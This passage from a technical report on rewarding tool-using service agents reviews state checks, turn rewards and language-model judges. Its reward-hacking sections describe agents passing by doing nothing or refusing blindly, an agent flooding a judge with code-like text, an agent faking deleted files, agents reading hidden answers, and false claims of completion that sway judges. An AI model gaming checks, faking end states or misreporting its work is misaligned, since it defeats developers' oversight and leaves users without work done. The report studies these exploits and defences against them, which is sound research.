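| Revised turn rewards | 66.7% | 69.5% |

The first version of the turn rewards left both models worse than before training. One problem was that it rewarded lookups, even though they were equally common in successful and failed rollouts. The revised version gave lookups a reward of 0.

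However, the runs also differed in length and learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model. Modecrua and colleagues attribute about 70% of the larger model's 14-point gap between outcome-only and first turn rewards to the learning rate, another 25% to updates spent on uninformative turns, and only 5% to rewards that pushed in the wrong direction. An earlier run with ordinary GRPO and a binary reward also scored 54.0%. The larger model's final gain of 1.5 points over outcome-only training amounts to three of 200 episodes. The pass rate also counts a half-finished rebooking and an untouched reservation as the same failure, so it can't show whether turn rewards made half-finished rebookings more common.

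*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* has a cleaner design, in which the researchers varied only the reward, but a different kind of task. Its agents search for flights, hotels and restaurants and write a travel plan, without changing a database. The researchers tested each model on 1,000 tasks. They also tested the models on general knowledge questions, which the training didn't cover. The last column gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average on those questions.

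| Reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Binary | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Credit for each complete group of rules | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Credit that also counts individual checks | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Individual checks at first, binary later | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

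The binary reward did well even for the smallest model. At that model's initial success rate of 6.9%, more than half of its groups of attempts would have contained no success if all tasks were equally hard. The most detailed reward gave the largest model its best travel score, but only 1.9 points above the binary reward, and the model's score on other questions fell by 5.2 points. Giving credit for complete groups of rules avoided that loss but lowered the travel planning score by about four points.

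Graded rewards helped more where success was rarer. Hu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on long computing tasks, such as repairing a corrupted retail database. On a separate set of computing and mathematics tasks, training with a binary reward left the model's average graded score unchanged at 0.25, while training with their progress reward raised it to 0.29. The share of tasks it fully solved at least once in five attempts rose from 6% to 11%, a difference of only one task. A variant that gave the current progress score as a reward at every turn also reached 0.29, but more of its training rollouts reached their length limit before submitting their work, which fits the theoretical warning about bonuses at every step.

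Credit for individual tool calls can also encourage the wrong behavior. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) gives about a third of the credit for choosing the right tool with the wrong parameters, and two-thirds for a well-formed call that fails. It also rewards covering the reference calls. This reward alone encourages the agent to make extra calls, so the paper adds a penalty for them. Removing the penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about 9 points. In *TIER* (2026), adding credit for calls that ran successfully, without also checking their structure, lowered accuracy. The model learned to send most requests to a few tools that reliably ran, so it earned the credit while giving wrong answers.

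## Reward hacking of state checks

A state check can reward bad work in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. An agent may pass by accident because the check has a gap. Training may then reinforce the behavior that passed until it becomes a habit. The agent may also interfere with the scoring. All three could happen with Ana's late return, which the shop's policy forbids.

| | What the agent does |
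|---|---|
| Accidental pass | It refuses the return without opening her order, and the unchanged database happens to be correct |
| Learned exploit | After many such rewards, it refuses every customer's return without opening the order |
| Tampering | It finds the reference actions for the task and copies them |

Only the learned exploit and the tampering are reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5's cabin upgrades in the airline domain fit none of the three rows, because they lowered the model's score.

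### Passing by doing nothing

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested τ-bench with an agent that stopped immediately without doing anything. It passed 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) and 7 of the 115 retail tasks (6%).

Some tasks have no write actions in their answer key. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. A competent agent looks up the booking, finds that the ticket is non-refundable and declines. Because declining is correct, the database should end in its initial state, s* = s₀. An agent that does nothing, without even reading the request, also leaves the database in that state. The task lists no required outputs, so this agent passes both the database check and the output check, and its reward is 1 × 1 = 1.

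A second test agent returned all the data it could find. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few more tasks need no database change and require only a short string such as "4". Similarly, WebArena's judge model accepts an empty reply for tasks whose correct answer is "N/A".

An agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks, beating GPT-4o, which solved about 35%. The do-nothing agent's lead grows under pass^k, because it behaves identically on every attempt and so scores 38% for any k.

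GPT-4o's 35% amounts to 17 or 18 tasks, fewer than the 19 that need no action, so it must have failed some of those 19. It probably failed them by making changes it should have refused. The refusal tasks therefore test whether an active agent can resist a customer's pressure, but they can't show whether the agent knew why it should refuse.

That gap matters more in training. Suppose five of eight rollouts read the fare rules and refuse, two refuse without reading them, and one issues the refund. The seven refusals each get an advantage of +0.38 and the rollout that issued the refund gets −2.65, so training reinforces the blind refusals as much as the informed ones. Hard tasks can make this worse. If the model almost never completes the tasks that need action, most of those groups contain no success and provide no training signal, so much of the remaining signal comes from tasks where refusing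 is right.

Zhao and colleagues left the communication check out of their training reward, so an agent that did nothing could pass at least 40% of these airline tasks. The model they trained started below that, at 36.0%. Its average score doesn't show how much of its later improvement came from refusing more often.

Later versions of the benchmark have closed only part of the gap. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) describes how the scoring changed between releases. Since March 2026, the scoring for 112 of the 114 standard retail tasks has included natural-language assertions as well as the database check, but only 40 of those tasks contain any assertions. The other 74 retail tasks still depend on the database alone. The airline score still uses the database and required outputs, so any assertions attached to airline tasks don't affect it.

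The telecom domain is better protected because an agent that does nothing should score 0. In 94 of its 114 standard tasks, the agent has to get a faulty phone working, and the other 20 also require particular actions.

An agent that wrongly refuses a request can also pass a state check if the expected database is unchanged. In the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. τ²-bench scored the run as a success because the expected final database was the same as the initial one and nothing else in the task required the returns. The experts judged the run a failure, so it is one of the audit's three false positives.

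This error is easier to fix than the refusal tasks. If the returns were allowed, adding them to the reference actions would make the transfer fail the check. For a justified refusal, the answer key is already correct, so the check needs other evidence that the agent did its job.

### Exploits learned in training

*Gaia2* provides the clearest report of a learned exploit. It used its verifier, which relies on a judge model to compare free text, as the reward in reinforcement learning. In the benchmark's search tasks, the only write action is the message that gives the user the answer, so the reward depended heavily on the judge model's assessment of that message.

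The agent learned to fill its message to the user with increasingly complex code-like text, which overwhelmed the judge model and led it to accept wrong answers. In the published example, the user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The judge accepted a message that began like an ordinary answer, continued as a long string of conditional code, and never named anyone.

The developers then added a check of the message's style to every task. The check stopped this exploit in later experiments, and they reported no further reward hacking. They don't say how many rollouts had used the exploit or how much reward it had earned.

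The verifier's high accuracy on hand-labelled runs was a poor predictor of this, because those runs came from agents attempting the benchmark, not from a model trained to produce messages the verifier would accept. An error that occurs in one of a thousand ordinary runs can become common when training rewards it.

Such reports are scarce. *Gaia2*'s appears to be the only published account of a model learning to exploit the check in a simulated service environment, and the weakness was in the judge model. There seems to be no well-documented case of a model learning to exploit a database comparison itself. The closest parallels come from other kinds of training:

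| Source | What the reward allowed | What the agent learned | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S1-VL* (2026), a model that reasons about scientific images | A perfect tool-use score for making no tool calls | To stop using tools | A bonus for using at least one tool |
| *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), an agent that navigates simulated screens | Reward based mainly on the last turn | To end episodes early | Fewer kinds of action, mostly clicks |
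| *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), an agent that uses chemistry tools | Credit for required calls, with no penalty for extra ones | To call everything | A penalty for unnecessary calls |

The image model's exploit closely resembles the do-nothing result. The model earned full marks for tool use by avoiding tools, which also removed the risk of a failed call. A service agent trained on many refusal tasks has a similar incentive, since it can't make a wrong change if it never writes to the database.

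*Tmax* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter agent, trained with reinforcement learning, that tried to fake the end state of a command-line task. While sorting financial documents, it accidentally deleted the originals. It then created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the invoice data by hand, reasoning that "the task evaluation likely checks the final state". The attempt scored 0. The developers found only one other clear case, in what they call a light check, and it also scored 0.

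The scarcity of reports could mean that state checks are hard to exploit. Zhao and colleagues argue that an all-or-nothing reward for completing the task helps, because the agent can't gain from its output format or the syntax of its tool calls. Their argument holds for rewards for individual calls, but an all-or-nothing reward doesn't protect tasks that an agent can complete by changing nothing. The scarcity could also mean that few developers look for exploits. Blind refusal is hard to notice in training curves, because the reward rises just as it would if the model were learning the policy.

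Undetected exploits may have wider effects. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on harmless exploits find new ones and sometimes misbehave in unrelated ways.

### Interfering with the scoring

Tampering requires access to something the scoring depends on, such as the answer key, the program that computes the score or the file that stores it. In τ-bench the agent can only send messages and call the service's tools, and Zhu and colleagues found that it couldn't reach the files behind those tools. The risk is greater when an agent can run commands. SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, stored its tests where the agent could overwrite them, and a test agent that did so scored 100% without doing any of the work.

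*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) collected examples from public agent runs and found reward hacking in 314 of 456 runs (69%). Its definition of reward hacking covers tampering, reading hidden answers and exploiting a weak success criterion, and it includes failed attempts.

The 69% doesn't measure how often agents cheat. The researchers drew on more than 31,000 public runs but kept only 456 with complete records, and some of the exploits in the collection had been deliberately elicited. One person proposed a label for each run, and three annotators then reviewed it independently.

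| Source | Runs in the collection | With reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3, command-line tasks | 383 | 252 |
| SkillsBench, tasks that test reusable agent skills | 55 | 48 |
| ClawsBench, office tasks on mock services | 18 | 14 |

The Terminal-Bench runs came from automated checks by the benchmark's maintainers, not from ordinary use. Only ClawsBench resembles the environments in this report, and its 18 runs cover 12 variants of one environment. Nearly all the exploits in ClawsBench involved reading protected information, not altering the score.

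Zheng and colleagues also report that almost none of the attempts could be linked to the reward using the benchmarks' own logs, so it was rarely clear whether an exploit had worked. This is mostly because a log of the agent's actions doesn't record which files the scoring program later read. For 43% of the exploits, however, the annotators couldn't identify a known type of weakness that had made them possible, and about half of those could not have worked because they relied on a flaw that the scoring program didn't have.

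Other exploits clearly succeeded. In a task about matching customer records, one agent downloaded a public copy of the hidden answers, converted them to the required format and received full reward. Another agent matched the records honestly and got the same score. Both files passed the same tests, so only a log of how each agent produced its file could distinguish them.

The median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through the run, after a period of legitimate work, so a reviewer who reads only the beginning of each run would miss most of the exploits.

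### Evidence of work when nothing should change

The most direct remedy for the do-nothing result is to require evidence that the agent examined the case. For Ana's late return, the check could require the agent to look up order 1001 and tell her that it arrived on 4 May. An agent that never opened the order would be unlikely to give the right date.

*Salesforce Koa* (2026), a report on a business model trained to use tools, applies a version of this rule. In its simulated conversations, a judge model estimates how much of the customer's request the agent resolved. A question about the customer's own data counts as resolved only if the answer rests on a successful, relevant tool call. The reward drops to 0 if the agent makes the same call twice in a row, which discourages it from adding needless calls to the record. The rule doesn't extend to Koa's deterministic sandbox, where any run that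 reproduces the reference end state earns a reward of 1.

*EnvFactory* (2026) instead adds the two kinds of evidence together:

R = α × R_traj + (1 − α) × R_state − γ × P_length

Here R_traj measures how well the agent's calls match a reference sequence, R_state compares the final databases, and P_length penalises unnecessarily long sequences. On a refusal task whose reference contains only lookups, an agent that makes no calls gets R_traj = 0 and R_state = 1, for a total of 1 − α. If α were 0.3, it would earn 0.7, while an agent that made the expected lookups would earn about 1. That difference is enough to train the model to make the lookups, provided at least one rollout in the group makes them.

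An agent can also make the required call and ignore the result. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this kind of exploit "tool-call hacking" and studies it in research agents trained by reinforcement learning. The bonus in *S1-VL* would be easy to exploit this way, because a single call of any kind earns all of it. A check that requires the agent to report a fact from the record is harder to exploit, as long as the fact is hard to guess and the check rejects answers that recite the whole record. But such a check has the same weaknesses as other text checks, such as rejecting a correct date in an unexpected format.

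*StateForge* keeps only tasks that require a change to the database, so an idle agent earns no outcome reward. However, the model then never practises refusing, and it can learn to grant whatever the customer asks.

### Pairing refusals with requests to grant

A developer can keep refusal tasks and pair each one with a task where the agent should act. Ana requests the same refund in both versions, but in one she asks on 20 May, within the 30-day window, and in the other on 10 June, after it closes. An agent that always refuses passes only the June version, and one that always issues the refund passes only the May version, so both score 0 if credit requires passing both versions. An agent that guesses at random passes both a quarter of the time, so the test needs several pairs.

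During training, pairing also removes the incentive to refuse without checking the date. Suppose half the rollouts refuse and half issue the refund, whatever the date. In June, each refusal gets an advantage of +1 and each refund gets −1. In May, the signs are reversed. The two effects roughly cancel, while checking the date before deciding is reinforced in both versions.

This works only while the model still tries both actions. If it already refuses every refund, all eight rollouts pass in June and all eight fail in May. The rewards are then identical within each group, so the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore need to add the pairs before the model reaches that point, or first show it examples of successful refunds.

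The two versions should differ only in the fact that decides the case. If customers with invalid requests are always angrier, for example, the model can learn to refuse angry customers. A program can easily generate close pairs by changing one date or membership tier and recomputing the answer key. Even a perfect pair tests only one rule, so an agent that checks the delivery date but never verifies Ana's identity passes both versions.

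### Keeping the answers out of reach

The reference actions, the reference end state and the scoring program should sit outside the agent's environment. Zheng and colleagues estimated which of their recorded exploits each of six protective measures would have prevented. Running the scoring program in a separate environment would have prevented the exploits in 82–95% of the affected tasks for four types of weakness, including reading hidden answers and altering files used in scoring. Blocking network access would have prevented only about 2%, because most of the exploits were local. These figures cover known exploits, and an agent might look for another route if one were closed.

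None of the six measures helped when a scoring program treated a crash as a pass, or when the success criterion was too weak. The do-nothing result is an example of a weak criterion. The idle agent passes without access to the answer key, so isolating the key does not prevent this.

Isolation also doesn't stop a mock service from leaking protected information through the records that agents have to read. In some of the collected exploits, the information was in a mailbox or chat database that the agent was allowed to search, so whoever writes the data has to keep it out of those records. Scoring during an episode can also expose the answer. τ-bench's reward function leaves the reference end state in the environment, so a developer who used it to give rewards after each turn would let the agent read the correct records on its next turn.

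Detailed logs help catch reward hacking that isolation misses. *BenchShield* records which files the agent reached, what entered the scoring and where the reward came from. In a test on 144 runs, it reached a verdict on 126 and was correct on 96% of those. It cleared none of the deliberate exploits, but it wrongly flagged three honest agents. A language model given only the task, the agent's transcript and the outcome was correct 36% of the time. The full analysis, including its own language-model reviewers, cost $5 to $10 per run, which is affordable for a benchmark but not for every rollout in training.

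### Running trivial agents before release

The idle agent needs no language model, so running it costs almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of such agents alongside the real results. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA had done so. If the τ-bench results had shown the idle agent's 38% next to GPT-4o's 35%, readers would have seen the problem at once.

A mock service needs a few more trivial agents than the one that does nothing:

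- one that transfers every customer to a human;
- one that refuses every request politely;
- one that grants every request on the first matching record;
- one that recites every record it can read.

The agent that always transfers might have exposed the faulty task about two returns. A developer should check whether each task that any of these agents passes was passed deservedly. Some passes will be deserved, since a transfer is sometimes the right answer.

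A low score for trivial agents shows only that the simplest shortcuts fail. *Gaia2* tested its verifier by altering reference actions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, and acknowledges that such tests catch only behaviour someone has anticipated. They would not have included an agent that answers in conditional code, because nobody would have expected one.

The same limit applies to encouraging results from ordinary agents. Vaghasiya and colleagues found no false positives in Tool-Veritas. But only the 55 of its 420 runs that experts judged to be failures could have produced one, so the 95% interval for the false positive rate extends to about 6.5%. The audit also didn't involve training a model against the check.

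Developers who train on a state check therefore need to keep reading high-scoring rollouts throughout training. Sudden changes help them decide where to look. In *GUI Exploration Lab*, the exploit appeared as a rapid rise in reward while the agent's output became much shorter. For a service agent, the equivalent warning would be a rising score on refusal tasks with fewer lookups.

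## Adding a language-model judge to the state check

A judge model that reads a whole episode may catch a good or bad solution that whoever wrote the state check didn't anticipate. But judges make mistakes too, so a developer who uses both has to decide which result to use when they disagree. AWM, the pipeline that generated 1,000 environments, leaves the decision to the judge, while the Tool-Veritas benchmark uses code to make the final decision on facts.

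AWM uses code to gather evidence and GPT-5 to judge the run. For example, one task asks the agent to save the song "Blinding Lights" to a playlist called "Driving Vibes". The code compares the playlist before and after the episode and reports which tracks are new and whether the song is among them. GPT-5 receives this report, a description of success, and the record of the agent's run, and classifies the run as completed, partially completed, an agent error or an environment error.

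Under its instructions, the judge should count a task as completed only if the database confirms it, but it should also "not fully rely on" the code's results, which may be wrong. The judge can therefore pass a run that the code's evidence contradicts.

In Tool-Veritas, which Vaghasiya and colleagues built in response to their audit, code tests the required conditions after each turn. Each condition g is 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the program multiplies them:

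C = g₁ × g₂ × … × gₘ

If any condition fails, C is 0 and the task fails, regardless of the judge model's assessment. If C is 1, the judge can still fail the run based on qualities that are hard to express as conditions, such as clear communication.

### The same mistake in both designs

Wang and colleagues describe an AWM episode in which the agent had to add a session to an event. A tool-calling error misled the agent into creating a duplicate event, and the agent then added the session to the duplicate. That last call succeeded, so a judge reading only the agent's run could easily conclude that the task was complete.

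AWM's code showed that the original event hadn't changed, and the judge rejected the run on this evidence. Tool-Veritas would also reject the run, but the judge would never run, because the condition "the original event contains the new session" is false and so C = 0.

The two designs can give different verdicts if the agent notices its mistake and also adds the session to the original event, but leaves the duplicate in place. Tool-Veritas would then pass the run on the facts unless the task had a condition against extra events. AWM's judge could flag the duplicate without such a condition, because the run shows the agent creating it.

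A second AWM episode shows why a developer might want the judge to overrule code. The agent tried to create a routine, but the environment malfunctioned and the database showed no change. A check that required a change would have failed the run, but the judge concluded from the agent's run that the goal had been met. In Tool-Veritas, the verdict would depend on how the author wrote the condition. A check that the routine exists could pass, but a check that the agent added it would fail, and no judge could overrule that failure.

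### Judge only, code only and both

Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with each kind of reward. The table shows the models' success rates, in percent, on the corrected version of τ²-bench.

| Parameters | Before training | Judge only | Code only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| 8 billion | 26.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| 14 billion | 36.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

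The combined reward did best at every model size. Either method alone left the largest model worse than before training, and code alone improved only the 8-billion-parameter model.

Wang and colleagues' results give mixed support to their claim that code-only reward improves on judge-only reward. Across τ²-bench, BFCLv3 and MCP-Universe, code alone scored higher in only three of the nine comparisons. On MCP-Universe, the judge alone did better at all three sizes and came within three tasks of the combined reward each time.

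The AWM paper attributes the weakness of code-only reward to faults in the generated environments, which can make the code reject good work. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* offers some support for this, because agents in its unchecked environments learned poorly from a reward given only at the end. AWM's check functions also come from a language model, so they can contain mistakes too.

AWM's judge can't compensate for most environment faults, because a run stopped by a broken tool earns 0 with or without the judge. The judge helps only when the state check would reject a successful run or accept a flawed one. Runtime errors were rare in training, although silent faults could have affected more episodes.

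The combined method also gave 0.1 for partial completion, while the code-only reward was always 1 or 0. Partial credit let the model learn from groups without a complete success, which could explain some of the gap. One could test this by adding the same partial credit to the code-only reward, or by repeating the comparison in repaired environments. The published comparison does neither, so the share due to faulty environments is unknown.

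### How consistent the judges are

A program gives the same verdict each time it checks the same two databases, but a judge model may not. Wang and colleagues took 100 runs from the training of their 8-billion-parameter model and had three judges assess each run five times, using evidence from the code.

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict all five times, completed or not | 90.8% | 82.0% | 76.3% |
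| Pairs of verdicts that agree | 95.5% | 91.8% | 88.1% |
| Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' κ, maximum 1) | 0.891 | 0.826 | 0.728 |
| Same verdict all five times, four classes | 82.7% | 65.0% | 69.5% |

The four-class row matters because AWM gives a reward of 0.1 for partial completion, so moving between classes can change the reward even when neither verdict is "completed".

Inconsistent verdicts add noise to training. Suppose all 16 rollouts in a group do the same borderline thing and the judge passes only one. That rollout gets an advantage of +3.87. A program would have scored all 16 alike, so the group would not have changed the model.

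These figures compare each judge with itself, so they measure consistency rather than accuracy. A judge that always accepted the session with the duplicate event would be perfectly consistent. The test also left out GPT-5, the model that judged the training runs.

### What the Tool-Veritas results support

Tool-Veritas's verdicts agreed with those of human experts in 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5%, and all 19 errors were false negatives. When Vaghasiya and colleagues audited other benchmarks, agreement ranged from 69% for LiveMCPBench to about 90% for τ²-bench.

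The comparison favours Tool-Veritas, but its developers ran the comparison and caution that the tasks and models differed from those in the audit. Clearer or easier tasks would produce more agreement with any scoring method. A fair test would apply several scoring methods to the same runs.

The result is also weak evidence about the judge, which failed only two of the runs that had met every condition. The published totals don't show whether it was right to fail them. The 95.5% is therefore mainly evidence for using well-written conditions.

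*LiveMCP-101* (2025) found something similar for judges with a narrow task. It mostly limits its judge to handling differences in answer format, and the judge's agreement with experts on results exceeded 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### When a judge replaces the state check

*LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and He, 2025) uses a judge to decide the outcome of 95 everyday tasks that draw on 527 tools. It uses a judge because a fixed answer key is impractical when the data behind some tasks changes and many tasks have several valid solutions.

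Vaghasiya and colleagues ran this benchmark 23 times with the same model and settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. A developer who ran the benchmark once before and once after changing the agent could mistake this variation for progress.

The judge accounts for only part of the spread, because the agent also acted afresh in each run and a language model wrote new grading criteria for each task before the judge applied them. If each of the 95 tasks independently had a 69.4% chance of passing, the standard deviation would be √(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 4.7 percentage points, which is close to the observed spread. Isolating the judge's share would require scoring the same recorded runs repeatedly. The default judge was GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than the benchmark's paper recommends.

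The experts' disagreement is more direct evidence against this judge. They disputed 29 of its 95 verdicts, about three times the share for τ²-bench.

### Judges that believe the agent

A judge reads what the agent wrote, so the agent's wording can influence the verdict. Advani tested five judge models on τ²-bench runs, asking them to distinguish real successes from failed runs that ended with a claim of success. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a false claim as more suspicious than a real success, so guessing would score 50%. No combination of judge and prompt exceeded 65%, even with the full task specification. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher when the agent's closing message was removed (64%) than when the judge could read the entire run (58%).

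In a small follow-up test, Advani rewrote agents' honest admissions of failure as confident claims of completion. This changed the judge's verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases, although the agents' actions were the same. In training, such a judge would reward agents for falsely claiming completion rather than admitting failure.

These judges read conversations and tool replies but received no comparison of the databases. AWM's judge receives one, which should make it harder to fool, but nobody has repeated the rewriting test on it.

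A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it can read. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared judges at Amazon with the τ²-bench reward. The benchmark failed 40.2% of all conversations, and 20.0% of those accepted by a judge that read the tool calls and the customer's goal. Some of that 20.0% may have been good runs that the benchmark wrongly failed. A version of the judge that read neither the tool calls nor the goal separated successes from failures no better than guessing.

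The better-informed judge ranked 25 agent configurations in almost the same order as the benchmark. But when two configurations had similar rewards, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, and averaging four judges didn't help. Bodhwani and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to GPT-5.5's ratings. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing a judge from a different company than the agent.

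### What a judge adds to a correct database

Judges are most useful for faults that leave the database correct. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in runs from a simulated support desk. In one kind of fault, the agent issued a refund without first checking eligibility. If the customer was due a full refund, the end state was still correct, so a state check would pass the run.

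A 14-billion-parameter judge told to check every step flagged all 50 runs with this fault and none of 100 clean runs. A program with eight fixed rules did the same and takes almost no compute to run. The judge also caught all 50 cases of another fault, where the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, but the program caught none of them.

The same judge missed most false statements in the agent's reply. Mohammadi added one of four invented statements to otherwise correct runs, for example that the agent had also cancelled a subscription. The judge caught a false promise of a voucher all eight times, but it caught the other three statements only once in 42 runs. This is a problem for Tool-Veritas, which relies on the judge to assess the quality of confirmations. A separate check of each claim against the tool record would be safer.

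Asking the judge three times and taking the majority verdict raised the time per run from 10.4 to 30.2 seconds without a measurable gain, because the three answers usually contained the same mistake. A smaller judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. Testing it only on faulty runs would have shown a high detection rate but none of these false alarms.

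### Cost and choice of design

The cost and latency of a judge are rarely decisive. AWM's judge added about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 rollouts, or roughly $170 over 96 steps. Advani measured about four seconds per judge call, but AWM runs its judge calls in the background while it collects the next rollouts.

It is better to let code decide when the records are reliable and someone has tested the conditions on both good and bad runs. This suits published benchmarks because anyone can reproduce the factual verdicts. It also suits long training runs, where the model has many chances to find wording that sways a judge, as happened during *Gaia2*'s training. For Ana's return, the run should fail if the refund is missing, whatever the agent writes.

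Letting the judge decide makes more sense for large generated collections whose checks nobody has reviewed. The expert audit took roughly 11 minutes per task, so reviewing AWM's 10,000 tasks at that rate would take about 1,800 hours. The judge should still receive the database changes, since AWM's judge-only reward brought no improvement on τ²-bench at any model size.

A developer can also choose between exact matching and a language-model judge for each task. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses exact matching when the reference answer remains valid. Otherwise, it uses a judge to check a single behaviour, which a 7-billion-parameter model can do.

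When the state check and the judge disagree during training, a developer could drop the rollout from its group and send the task for review. Some good runs would go unrewarded, but so would an agent that persuaded the judge to accept a missing refund.
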